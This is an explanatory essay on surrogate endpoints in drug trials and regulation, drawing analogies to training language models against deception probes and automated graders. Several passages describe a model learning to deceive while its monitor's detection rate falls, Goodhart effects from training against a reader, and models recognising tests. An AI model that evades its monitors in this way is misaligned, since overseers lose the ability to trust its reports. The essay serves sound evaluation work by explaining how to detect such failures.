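A drug can make a patient outcome Y worse even though it raises a surrogate S and a higher S improves Y. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) call this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, and show that it can happen with surrogates that satisfy several formal definitions of a good surrogate. Other researchers also use the term when S and Y are merely correlated.

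In a hypothetical drug trial, each group has 1,000 patients, and each patient's S is either good or poor. On placebo, 5 percent of patients with a good S die, compared with 10 percent of those with a poor S. The drug doubles the number of patients with a good S, from 400 to 800, but also raises everyone's risk of death by 5 percentage points.

| Group | Deaths with good S | Deaths with poor S | All deaths |
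|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20 of 400 (5%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 80 |
| Drug, if it acted only through S | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 |
| Drug, with the added risk | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 110 |

In both groups, patients with a good S die less often than those with a poor S. The drug gives more patients a good S, and deaths still rise from 80 to 110. If d is the risk that the drug adds by other means, the change in the risk of death is

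change in risk = −(0.80 − 0.40) × 0.05 + d = −0.02 + d

The drug therefore does harm whenever d is greater than 2 percentage points. Nobody can calculate d from measurements of S.

How much this matters depends on whether d grows with the benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers cancer treatments that carry a risk of fatal toxicity. If that risk is independent of the surrogate, improvements in the surrogate can still predict improvements in survival. If the risk rises in proportion to the benefit gained through the surrogate, survival may not improve at all. Training could resemble the second case if stronger pressure on a signal produced both more of the intended change and more side effects.

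The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions. One is that the treatment causes harm by a path that doesn't go through S. Another is confounding, in which a third factor influences both S and Y. For example, healthier patients may have both a better S and a better outcome, which could hide the fact that raising S is harmful. The third is that the treatment improves S in some patients while S affects the outcome in others.

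Suppose that an indicator S affects survival in only 10 of 100 patients, who live if S is good and die if it is poor. A drug changes S from good to poor in all 10 of them, and from poor to good in 30 of the other 90. S is then good in 20 more patients, but 10 more die, without any toxicity or confounding. Similarly, training a language model might improve a deception probe's score on thousands of routine prompts that the model would have answered honestly anyway, but worsen it on the few where deception was likely. The average score would improve while deception increased.

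In medicine, it is hard to check whether a treatment's effects on S and Y are related within individuals, because each patient in a trial either gets the treatment or does not. Margueritte and colleagues point out that even infinitely many randomised trials could not show this. It is easier to check in language models, because developers can give a set of prompts to the model before and after training, sample many responses from each version, and see whether the signal and the behaviour improved on the same prompts.

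Statisticians have worked out conditions that rule out the paradox. Hsiao and Parast (2026) explain in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that violates one may still be sound. They also argue that checking the conditions in a completed trial doesn't address what researchers need to know, which is whether the paradox will occur in a new trial that measures only S. The completed trial measured both S and Y, so researchers can already see whether the paradox occurred there.

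Hsiao and Parast estimate this probability from earlier trials. They fit one curve relating S to Y in the treated patients and another in the untreated patients, and estimate how much the curves vary from trial to trial. They then simulate the new trial's outcomes many times (for example, 500) and count how often the treatment does harm. To apply this to language models, developers would need a series of training runs in which they had measured both the signal and the outcome. The estimate would also be unreliable if the earlier runs were not representative of the new one.

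### What a fall in the flagged rate can mean

Fleming and DeMets's scheme assumes that researchers measure the surrogate correctly. That was reasonable for torcetrapib, which really did raise HDL. An interpretability signal can improve because the reader has become worse at detecting the behaviour. For a reader that flags suspicious responses, the share it flags depends on its accuracy as well as on the behaviour:

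flagged rate = behaviour rate × true positive rate + (1 − behaviour rate) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of responses the reader flags among those without the behaviour. Suppose a model deceives in 20% of its responses, and the reader flags 90% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. The reader then flags 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 18.8% of all responses.

After training against the reader, the reader flags 2 percent of responses. If it is as accurate as before, the model now deceives in (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1 percent, of its responses, and the training has worked very well. But the model may still deceive in 20 percent of its responses, in which case the reader now detects only (0.02 − 0.80 × 0.01) / 0.20, or 6 percent, of the deceptive ones.

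There are many possibilities between these two. If the false positive rate is still 1 percent, a flagged rate of 2 percent fits any combination for which

true positive rate = 0.01 + 0.01 / behaviour rate

For example, deception may have halved to 10 percent with a true positive rate of 11 percent, or doubled to 40 percent with a true positive rate of 3.5 percent.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use a screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate, and gave the correction used above to get 1.1 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models' answers, estimating the grader's error rates from a set of answers that people have also labelled.

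Those error rates must be measured separately for each model being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on exam questions. The paper scored each grader by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. In biology, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using one model's error rates for both could reverse the comparison, giving a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

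Both were publicly released models, and the study did not train either one against the grader. Training also produces a different model, so a reader's error rates may change, and training against that reader gives them another reason to change. A developer who applied the old 90 percent true positive rate to the trained model would report 1.1 percent deception even if the real rate were 20 percent.

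A reader can also have a low flagged rate because it never detected problems well. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that graded them wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the check ignored those notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. If a check never flags a quality problem, its true positive rate and false positive rate are both zero. The correction then divides by zero, and the flagged rate contains no information about quality.

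To find out why the flagged rate fell, developers need to label some of the trained model's responses without using the reader. The same example shows that it matters which responses they label.

| Deceptive share among | If deception fell to 1.1% | If deception is still 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 51% | 60% |
| Unflagged responses | 0.1% | 19% |
| All responses | 1.1% | 20% |

Checking a random sample of all responses would show clearly whether the training had worked. Out of 200, about 2 would be deceptive if it had, and about 40 if the model were deceiving as often as before. Checking only the flagged responses would hardly help, because about half of them are deceptive in either case.

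The same labels provide a new estimate of the true positive rate. If 40 responses in the sample were deceptive and the reader had flagged only two or three of them, it would clearly have stopped working. The estimate is harder to make when deception has become rare. At a rate of 1.1 percent, developers would have to label about 4,500 responses to find 50 deceptive ones. Lies collected before training are a poor substitute, because the reader may still detect those but miss the kind the trained model now tells. A held-out reader can provide further evidence, but training may have changed its accuracy too.

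Developers can also combine a small number of labels with the reader's results on a large number of responses. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, treat a model's predictions as surrogate outcomes and correct them using a subset with known outcomes. The simplest version of this approach, for a randomly chosen subset, is

estimate = behaviour rate in the subset + (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the subset)

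If 20 percent of the labelled responses are deceptive, and the reader flags 2 percent of responses both in the labelled subset and overall, the estimate is 20 percent. The reader's failure does not bias the estimate, because the labels determine its level. An accurate reader makes the estimate more precise by correcting for chance differences between the labelled subset and the rest.

### Goodhart effects in drug trials and in training

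In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when people use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people apply it to any measure that gets worse when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure, M, can weaken its relationship with a goal, G. The four often occur together.

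Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If M equals G plus noise, choosing the highest M also selects for high noise. When G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that scores two points above average on M is expected to be only one point above average on G. No imperfect measure avoids this effect, but it is mild. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four categories, notes that the option with the highest M is still the best choice if this is the only problem. The effect occurs when a company uses small biomarker trials to pick the most promising of several drugs, or a developer uses a probe to pick the best of 32 responses.

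Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes M outside the range in which people observed its relationship with G. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, who was 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In the ACCORD trial, treating people with type 2 diabetes aggressively to bring their HbA1c down to normal increased mortality. Researchers fit a probe to the activations a model produces before training, and a linear approximation that works well on those activations may fail once training has moved them. A KL penalty can reduce this risk by keeping the model close to its starting point, although a small change in outputs does not guarantee a small change in activations.

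Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure, M, without changing the goal, G. For example, basketball players are tall, but taking up basketball does not make anyone taller. A medical example is trying to protect a baby from HIV by raising the pregnant mother's CD4 count. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where someone changes only the measure, such as a teacher altering grades.

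According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal Goodhart does not occur when people only select cases with a high M. This is a reason to expect less trouble from best-of-n sampling than from training. A response chosen for its low deception score still comes from the unaltered model, so the usual correlation between score and honesty holds, apart from regressional and extremal effects. Training, by contrast, can change the score directly. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, but one would be training that shifted activations along a probe's direction without changing the model's answers.

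Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include agents who respond to an incentive, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Drug trials show the regressional, extremal and causal effects. The people who run a trial can also respond to incentives, for instance by choosing an endpoint that makes the drug look good, but the drug itself doesn't change in response to the choice of biomarker. Training does change a model's weights in response to the chosen signal, so if making the reader less accurate lowers the loss, training will tend to do that.

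Gradient descent has no goals, so it is debatable whether this counts as adversarial. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category is too broad to be very useful, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the other categories are defined statistically. Still, a model that happens to get a better score differs in practice from one that deliberately seeks it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for deliberate manipulation, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of it. Recent Claude models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so that assumption is less safe now.

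Optimising a measure too much can be useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call weak Goodhart in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, or harmful, which they call strong Goodhart. They prove that which case applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large gaps between M and G occur. With a long tail, the highest scores can come mainly from large errors, and pushing M further can make G worse. For a deception reader, the dangerous errors are seriously deceptive responses that get excellent scores. The original model may produce these so rarely that a test on several thousand responses contains none, but training that rewards the score can then make them common.

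## Statistical and regulatory tests of a surrogate endpoint

Statisticians have developed formal tests of whether a surrogate can replace an outcome, and regulators and insurers use some of them to decide which surrogates to accept. The tests need data on both the surrogate, S, and the outcome, Y. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) lists more than thirty methods published since 1989. The most influential ones either examine how a treatment's effect reaches the outcome or compare its effects across many trials.

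### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition. For a valid surrogate, a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. His main criterion is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

where Z is 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for the comparison group. For anyone who already knows a patient's S, learning which treatment the patient took gives no further information about Y. S must also predict Y.

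In the previous section's invented trial, a drug doubled the number of patients with a good S. When the drug acted only through S, 5 percent of patients with a good S and 10 percent of those with a poor S died in both the drug and placebo groups, so S met the criterion. When the drug also had a toxic effect, 10 percent of patients with a good S died on the drug and 5 percent on placebo, so S did not meet it.

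Researchers usually check the criteria with four significance tests, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applied to a multiple sclerosis drug. The treatment must have a significant effect on Y and on S, S and Y must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on Y must stop being significant after adjustment for S.

The last test is weak because a small trial may fail to detect an effect that exists. Suppose the invented drug's toxicity added only 1 percentage point to the risk of death, which would cancel half of its benefit. With 1,000 patients in each group, the trial would probably miss this, and S would pass the last test. The requirement for a significant effect on Y can also make a perfect surrogate fail. If the drug acted only through S, deaths would fall from 80 to 60, but that difference would not be statistically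 significant (p = 0.08). *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives low statistical power as a main reason why a single trial can rarely verify Prentice's criterion.

Margueritte and colleagues point out that randomising the treatment does not remove confounding between S and Y. Many patients with a good S on placebo were probably healthy to begin with, whereas some of those with a good S on the drug have it only because of the drug. Comparing the two groups at the same value of S therefore compares patients whose underlying health differs, which can mislead us in either direction about whether the surrogate is sound.

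*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because few biomarkers capture everything a treatment does. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* says the criteria are important as a concept but of limited use in practice.

### The proportion of the treatment effect explained

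Because few surrogates capture the whole effect, Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of it a surrogate captures. As *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) explains, their method fits a regression of Y on the treatment, adds S to the regression, and looks at how much the treatment's coefficient changes:

proportion explained = 1 − β_adjusted / β

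Here β is the treatment's effect on Y without S in the regression, and β_adjusted is its effect with S included. The proportion is 1 if adding S reduces the coefficient to zero, and 0 if adding S leaves it unchanged.

The result is often not a proportion at all. In the invented trial, the drug's effect through S lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points:

| Risk added by toxicity | Total effect on risk (β) | Effect after adjusting for S | "Proportion explained" |
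|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −2 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 point | −1 | +1 | 200% |
| 5 points | +3 | +5 | −67% |

A proportion explained below 0 or above 100 percent can be a sign that the drug has opposing effects. But values inside that range can mislead too. If a drug has a harmful side effect and an unrelated benefit of the same size, the proportion explained is 100 percent even though the surrogate S reflects neither effect.

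The estimate is also unstable when the treatment has a small effect, because β is in the denominator. With 60 deaths on the drug and 80 on placebo, the 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from −4.2 to +0.2 percentage points. The true value could be close to zero, so the ratio could be very large, either positive or negative. One alternative, proposed by Wang and Taylor in 2002, estimates how large the treatment effect would be if the treated patients had the same distribution of S as the control group. This allows more flexible models, but the estimate still describes only the treatments studied.

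### Individual-level and trial-level association

In 1998, Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs proposed two measures for a single trial: the association between S and Y among patients, adjusted for treatment, and the ratio of the treatment's effect on Y to its effect on S. Researchers can use this ratio to predict a new treatment's effect on Y only if the ratio stays the same across treatments, which a single trial cannot show. Margueritte and colleagues similarly point out that, for any variable the treatment changes, some multiplier makes the treatment's average effect on that variable match its effect on the outcome.

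In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and others extended the approach to many trials. In each trial, the model for a patient's surrogate and outcome is

S = μ_S + αZ + e_S

Y = μ_Y + βZ + e_Y

The μ terms are averages in the comparison group, α and β are the treatment's effects on S and Y, and the e terms are differences between patients that treatment does not explain. Two measures follow from the model:

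- R²_indiv, the individual-level association, is the squared correlation between e_S and e_Y. It measures how well S predicts Y from one patient to another on the same treatment.
- R²_trial, the trial-level association, is the share of the variation in β between trials that α explains. In the full version, μ_S can also help to predict β.

The two can differ completely. The table below shows six invented trials, each of a different drug, that measured two blood markers. Among patients on the same treatment, each marker has a correlation of 0.9 with survival in every trial, so R²_indiv is 0.81 for both.

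| Trial | Effect on marker A (points) | Effect on marker B (points) | Effect on survival (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +7 | +1 |
| 2 | +4 | +9 | +3 |
| 3 | +6 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | +8 | +5 | +2 |
| 5 | +10 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | +12 | +11 | +3 |

R²_trial is 0.003 for marker A and 0.90 for marker B. A doctor could use either marker to judge which patients are likely to live longer, but only marker B helps to judge which drugs lengthen life. In trial 5, marker A rose by 10 points and survival fell by one month. A developer relying on trial 1 alone, where marker A rose by 2 points and survival by one month, might wrongly have expected patients in trial 5 to gain five months.

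For a language model, a response corresponds to a patient and a training run corresponds to a trial. A probe's accuracy on one model's responses is therefore individual-level evidence, however high it is.

Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes had already published a Bayesian model of the trial-level relationship in 1997. Written with the symbols used here, it is

β ~ N(a + bα, τ²)

This means that a treatment's effect on the outcome varies around a straight line, a + bα, with variance τ². For a good surrogate, b is not zero and a is zero, so a treatment that doesn't change S is expected not to change Y. For a perfect surrogate, τ² is also zero. Marker B falls somewhat short, with an intercept of −0.9. This predicts that a drug with no effect on the marker would shorten survival by nearly a month, although with six trials the intercept may differ from zero by chance.

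Many outcomes, such as whether a patient had a stroke, do not fit models built for continuous measurements. Later methods therefore use information theory to put different kinds of outcome on the same scale. Weir and Taylor describe R²_h, which measures the proportion of uncertainty about Y that knowing S removes:

R²_h = 1 − EP(Y | S) / EP(Y)

EP is entropy power, a measure of uncertainty. The same formula, applied to treatment effects instead of patients' values, gives a trial-level version.

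Trial-level analysis has supported some surrogates. In the talk that the Institute of Medicine summarised in 2011, Thomas Fleming cited a combined analysis of 18 randomised trials in patients after colon cancer surgery. Treatments improved survival in proportion to how much they delayed or prevented recurrence. But Fleming remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least", and in this disease recurrence comes so close to death that using it as the endpoint saves little time.

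The method's main practical drawback is that it needs many trials that measured the outcome, and these are often missing because the outcome takes so long to observe. The relationship may also not hold for a new kind of treatment. Fleming agreed that a surrogate looks stronger when treatments with diverse mechanisms all show the same relationship, but he noted that the evidence on blood lipids had seemed to meet that standard until torcetrapib. Nobody assigns drugs to trials at random, so a high R²_trial can reflect other differences between the trials, such as how ill the patients were.

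### The surrogate threshold effect

A high R²_trial does not tell a drug company how large an effect on the surrogate it needs. In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on S that predicts a benefit on Y with reasonable confidence. It is usually the value of α at which the lower limit of the 95 percent prediction interval for β reaches zero. With a simple straight-line fit to n trials, the lower limit is

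a + bα − t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (α − ᾱ)² / Σ(αᵢ − ᾱ)²)

Here, s measures how far the trials scatter around the line, ᾱ is the average effect on S, and t is a multiplier that depends on n (2.78 for six trials).

The line for marker B predicts some benefit for any drug that raises the marker by more than 2.4 points. The surrogate threshold effect is higher, at 8.3 points, because six trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Only the drugs in trials 2 and 6 exceed it. Marker A has no threshold, since the interval includes zero however much a drug raises the marker. These calculations treat the measured effects as exact, but real trials only estimate them, and a proper analysis has to allow for that.

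*Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026) notes that researchers typically calculate the threshold after a surrogate has shown promise at both the individual and the trial level. Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate for overall survival, so the surrogate evaluated in this review is two steps removed from how long patients live.

A drug that exceeds the threshold is likely to have some benefit, but the benefit may be too small to matter. This prediction also depends on the new drug resembling the earlier ones, so a drug with a new kind of toxicity could exceed the threshold easily and still do harm.

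### Principal surrogacy

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed another definition in 2002, based on what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. Let S(1) and Y(1) be a patient's surrogate and outcome with the drug, and S(0) and Y(0) the same patient's values without it. S is a principal surrogate if the drug has no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate it would not change. For average effects, this means

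E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s] = 0 for every value s

With this property, called causal necessity, a drug could not kill patients without changing their surrogate value. The definition avoids comparing different kinds of people who have the same surrogate value after treatment.

Nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1) for the same patient. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) explains that researchers therefore don't know which patients belong in the comparison, and generally cannot estimate the effects without further assumptions. Some methods assume S(0) is the same for everyone. That is reasonable for some vaccines, because people who have never been exposed to a virus usually have no antibodies to it without vaccination.

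Meeting the definition does not guarantee good predictions. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) cites examples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim of a surrogate that meets the definition but is useless for prediction, and of one that predicts treatment effects reliably but fails the definition. The surrogate paradox can also occur with a principal surrogate.

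### AI predictions as surrogates

Medical researchers have begun to use the output of AI models as surrogates, which raises a statistical problem closer to the one with interpretability signals. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram. Researchers train the model on untreated patients whose later health they know. They then apply it to recordings made before and after a new treatment, and estimate the benefit from the change in predicted risk.

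This works only if the relationship between the recording and heart failure is the same after treatment as in the untreated patients. Dean and colleagues stress that this requirement is much stronger than a high correlation. The treatment has to change the risk of heart failure in a way that appears in the recording and that the model has learned to recognise. Nobody can test this assumption from the treated patients' recordings alone. When it is doubtful, Dean and colleagues collect a small number of actual outcomes and use them to correct the estimate.

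They are more confident about AI that automates an existing measurement. The FDA has accepted an AI tool for grading liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a fatty liver disease. If the tool grades accurately, its scores are as good as a pathologist's, although liver tissue is still a surrogate for how patients fare. Predicting heart failure from an electrocardiogram requires a further assumption about how the treatment works. A language model's deception probe requires a similar assumption, because researchers fit it to activations from before the training they want to assess.

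### How the FDA grades surrogates

US regulators place surrogates in three grades, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines as follows:

| Grade | Evidence | Use in drug approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Still under evaluation | None |
| Reasonably likely | Strong mechanistic or epidemiological reasons to expect a benefit, but too little clinical data to validate the surrogate | Accelerated approval, usually followed by confirmatory trials |
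| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit | Traditional approval without further trials of that benefit |

Validating a surrogate endpoint normally takes several randomised trials. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group accepts observational studies as support but generally not as proof. It cites the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which drugs that suppressed a strong predictor of sudden death increased deaths.

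The rule has exceptions for biomarkers that lie directly on the path of a disease or amount to the disease itself. The FDA treats the absence of hepatitis C virus twelve weeks after treatment as a validated surrogate, based on observational studies that linked it to later health. Doctors consider patients without the virus at that point cured. Slower loss of kidney function is another example. The blood-pressure drugs losartan and irbesartan slowed this loss, and longer follow-up showed that fewer patients developed kidney failure.

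A grade applies only within a context of use, which is a full statement of how and for what purpose people will use a measurement. For example, lower HbA1c is a validated surrogate for fewer small-vessel complications of diabetes, such as eye and kidney damage, but that validation does not extend to heart attacks.

The FDA applies the same principle in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. The 21st Century Cures Act requires the agency to publish this list, and the FDA updates it every six months. Each row specifies a disease, a patient population, a surrogate, the type of approval it can support and how the drug works. For example, lower LDL supports traditional approval of cholesterol drugs, while a reduction in amyloid plaques in the brain supports only accelerated approval of antibodies for early Alzheimer's disease. The FDA warns companies not to assume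 that a surrogate accepted in one setting will be acceptable in another.

The entries for osteoporosis show how a regulator can respond to a case like sodium fluoride. For postmenopausal women, the listed endpoint is new vertebral fractures that show up on scans. Bone density is acceptable for men and for steroid-induced osteoporosis, but only after the treatment has been effective against such fractures in postmenopausal women, a requirement fluoride would have failed.

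For a few surrogates, including blood pressure in people with hypertension, the table places no restriction on how the drug works. The evidence for blood pressure is unusually broad. According to the National Academies Press' *Evaluating and Regulating Biomarker Use*, an analysis of 147 randomised trials found that the main classes of drug prevented similar numbers of heart attacks and strokes for the same reduction in pressure, with minor exceptions. But blood pressure can still fail to reveal a drug's harms. The organisers of the ALLHAT trial, which compared several types of blood-pressure drug, stopped testing an alpha blocker because patients taking it had twice the risk of heart failure compared with those taking a diuretic.

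If confirmatory trials fail to show the benefit that a surrogate predicted, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of the table. The table does not explain why the agency accepts the surrogates it lists. Joshua Wallach, a researcher who studies surrogate endpoints, told MDedge that the table was a great first step towards transparency but lacked a key column showing the evidence for each surrogate.

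For cancer, that evidence is often weak or missing. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 FDA approvals of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2019, all based on surrogates. For 61 percent of the approvals, the reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. The correlation was 0.7 or lower for 16 percent and at least 0.85 for 5 percent, and most of the others had mixed results. A surrogate without a documented correlation may still predict survival, but nobody has shown that it does.

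### The Institute of Medicine's three steps

In 2010 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended evaluating every biomarker in three steps:

1. Analytical validation: does the test measure the biomarker accurately and reliably?
2. Qualification: does the evidence link the biomarker to the disease and the outcome, and do treatments that change the biomarker also change the outcome?
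3. Utilisation: is that evidence good enough for the particular use that someone proposes?

Tumour size shows why the first step matters. The Institute of Medicine found that hospitals used different scanners, software and rules for measuring tumours. Some recorded the longest diameter and others estimated the volume, although many tumours have irregular shapes and blurred edges. Qualification was also uncertain. Small tumours tend to grow faster than large ones, so shrinking a tumour may not extend a patient's life by much. In studies of locally advanced breast cancer, spread to the lymph nodes predicted survival but tumour size did not. The Institute's committee concluded that the data did not support tumour size as a surrogate endpoint.

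Good tests exist for two other biomarkers, C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) and troponin (which leaks from damaged heart muscle), so both passed the first step. The committee considered C-reactive protein useful for predicting risk and troponin useful for checking the safety of treatments, but it did not accept either as a surrogate for clinical outcomes.

Analytical validation receives little attention in debates about familiar biomarkers such as cholesterol, because laboratories can measure them well whatever drug a patient takes. By contrast, training a language model can change the true positive rate of a reader trained to interpret it, so developers would need to repeat analytical validation after each training run.

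### Germany's correlation thresholds

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug, while health insurers and the agencies that advise them decide whether it is worth paying for. Weir and Taylor explain that deciding whether to pay also requires an estimate of how large the benefit will be. They rank the evidence for this purpose in three levels. The lowest is biological plausibility, the middle is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome in patients, and the highest is randomised trials in which treatments changed both the surrogate and the outcome, ideally for the same disease and the same class of treatment.

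Few agencies have precise rules. Of 73 that one survey covered, 29 had guidance on surrogates. Only Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, known as IQWiG, discussed numerical cut-offs for the strength of the association. It set them out in IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), which applies them to the correlation between treatment effects:

- A correlation of at least 0.85 can prove that a surrogate is valid, if the validation study is highly reliable.
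- A correlation of 0.7 or lower in such a study proves that it is not valid.
- Anything between the two leaves the question open.

IQWiG judges whether a correlation is high by the lower limit of its confidence interval, which makes the standard much stricter. Marker B's correlation is 0.95, but with only six trials the 95 percent interval extends down to about 0.61. By the usual approximation, the correlation would need to be 0.98 with six trials, or 0.93 with 25, for the lower limit to exceed 0.85.

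When validity remains unclear, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect. Suppose a new drug raises marker B by 11 points. If the 95 percent confidence interval is 9 to 13 points, it lies above the threshold of 8.3, and IQWiG could accept this as proof of an effect on survival. If the 95 percent interval is 8 to 14 points, it extends below the threshold, but the 80 percent interval, about 9 to 13 points, still lies above it. IQWiG could then call the result an "indication", which is weaker than proof. Both conclusions assume a highly reliable validation study. IQWiG draws weaker conclusions from less reliable studies, and none if reliability is low.

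IQWiG also reviewed 15 publications on surrogates in colon cancer and 6 in breast cancer. None consistently met accepted quality standards. Two studies found a high correlation between survival without a recurrence and overall survival in early colon cancer, but IQWiG considered both too unreliable to prove anything.

Drug companies object that hardly any surrogate could pass. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated trials in which the true correlation was 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that reduced the rates of both progression and death by 30 percent, the threshold method produced proof only about 40 percent of the time. The correlation method did worse. Five trials are typical when agencies first assess a drug, so they suggest considering less conservative rules.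 Both work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from such a change. Still, when there are few trials, a standard strict enough to exclude bad surrogates will also reject many good ones.

### The record of accelerated approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic. It lets companies sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and has normally required confirmatory trials afterwards. It was soon used mainly for cancer drugs. In the mid-1980s the FDA had begun to require evidence that new cancer drugs lengthened patients' lives or improved their quality of life, but in 1996 it extended accelerated approval to cancer drugs with promising effects on surrogates such as tumour size.

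Some of these drugs were major advances. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* adds pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy for melanoma and lung cancer. If regulators had waited for survival data, patients who did not have years to wait would have missed such drugs.

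Naci and colleagues followed 90 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted from 2012 to 2020, each for a particular use of a cancer drug. By November 2024, the FDA considered the benefit verified for 51 of them. Companies had withdrawn 16, and 23 still had confirmatory trials under way.

The FDA sometimes judges a drug's benefit verified without evidence that the drug extends survival. More than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again in the confirmatory trial. Of the cancer approvals between 1992 and 2017 whose benefit the FDA judged verified, only 20 percent had shown improved overall survival, though some of the others may have helped patients in different ways.

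Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 people in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received the drugs during the early-access period. Of these, 45 percent took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit and 17 percent took one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months per person, but three approvals accounted for 68 percent of that gain. The additional cost was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

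These estimates assume that survival figures from clinical trials apply to Medicare patients, who are often older than trial participants, and that the drugs' relative effect stayed constant over time. They do not count improvements in quality of life. But the uneven distribution of benefits is probably real. Supporters of accelerated approval can cite the few drugs that saved a great many years of life, and critics can point out that more than half of the patients took drugs with no proven survival benefit.

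The FDA therefore needs to identify the failures quickly. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 31 withdrawn cancer approvals in the United States by August 2025. Of these, 23 had been based on single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. Withdrawing those 23 took five years on average, and more than ten in the slowest case. Of another 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had missed the deadline for their trials.

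Delays in confirming a drug's benefit are a bad sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to regular approval. Drugs with a large benefit in confirmatory trials tended to convert sooner, whereas those with a low benefit or safety concerns at the outset took longer. The study recommends that patients and doctors be cautious about a drug whose confirmatory trial is late. A company has little commercial reason to hurry a trial whose results could lead to its drug being withdrawn.

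### The 2022 reform and the rules in 2026

Congress addressed these delays in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report their trials' progress about every six months. It also gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if a trial fails or a company does not carry it out diligently.

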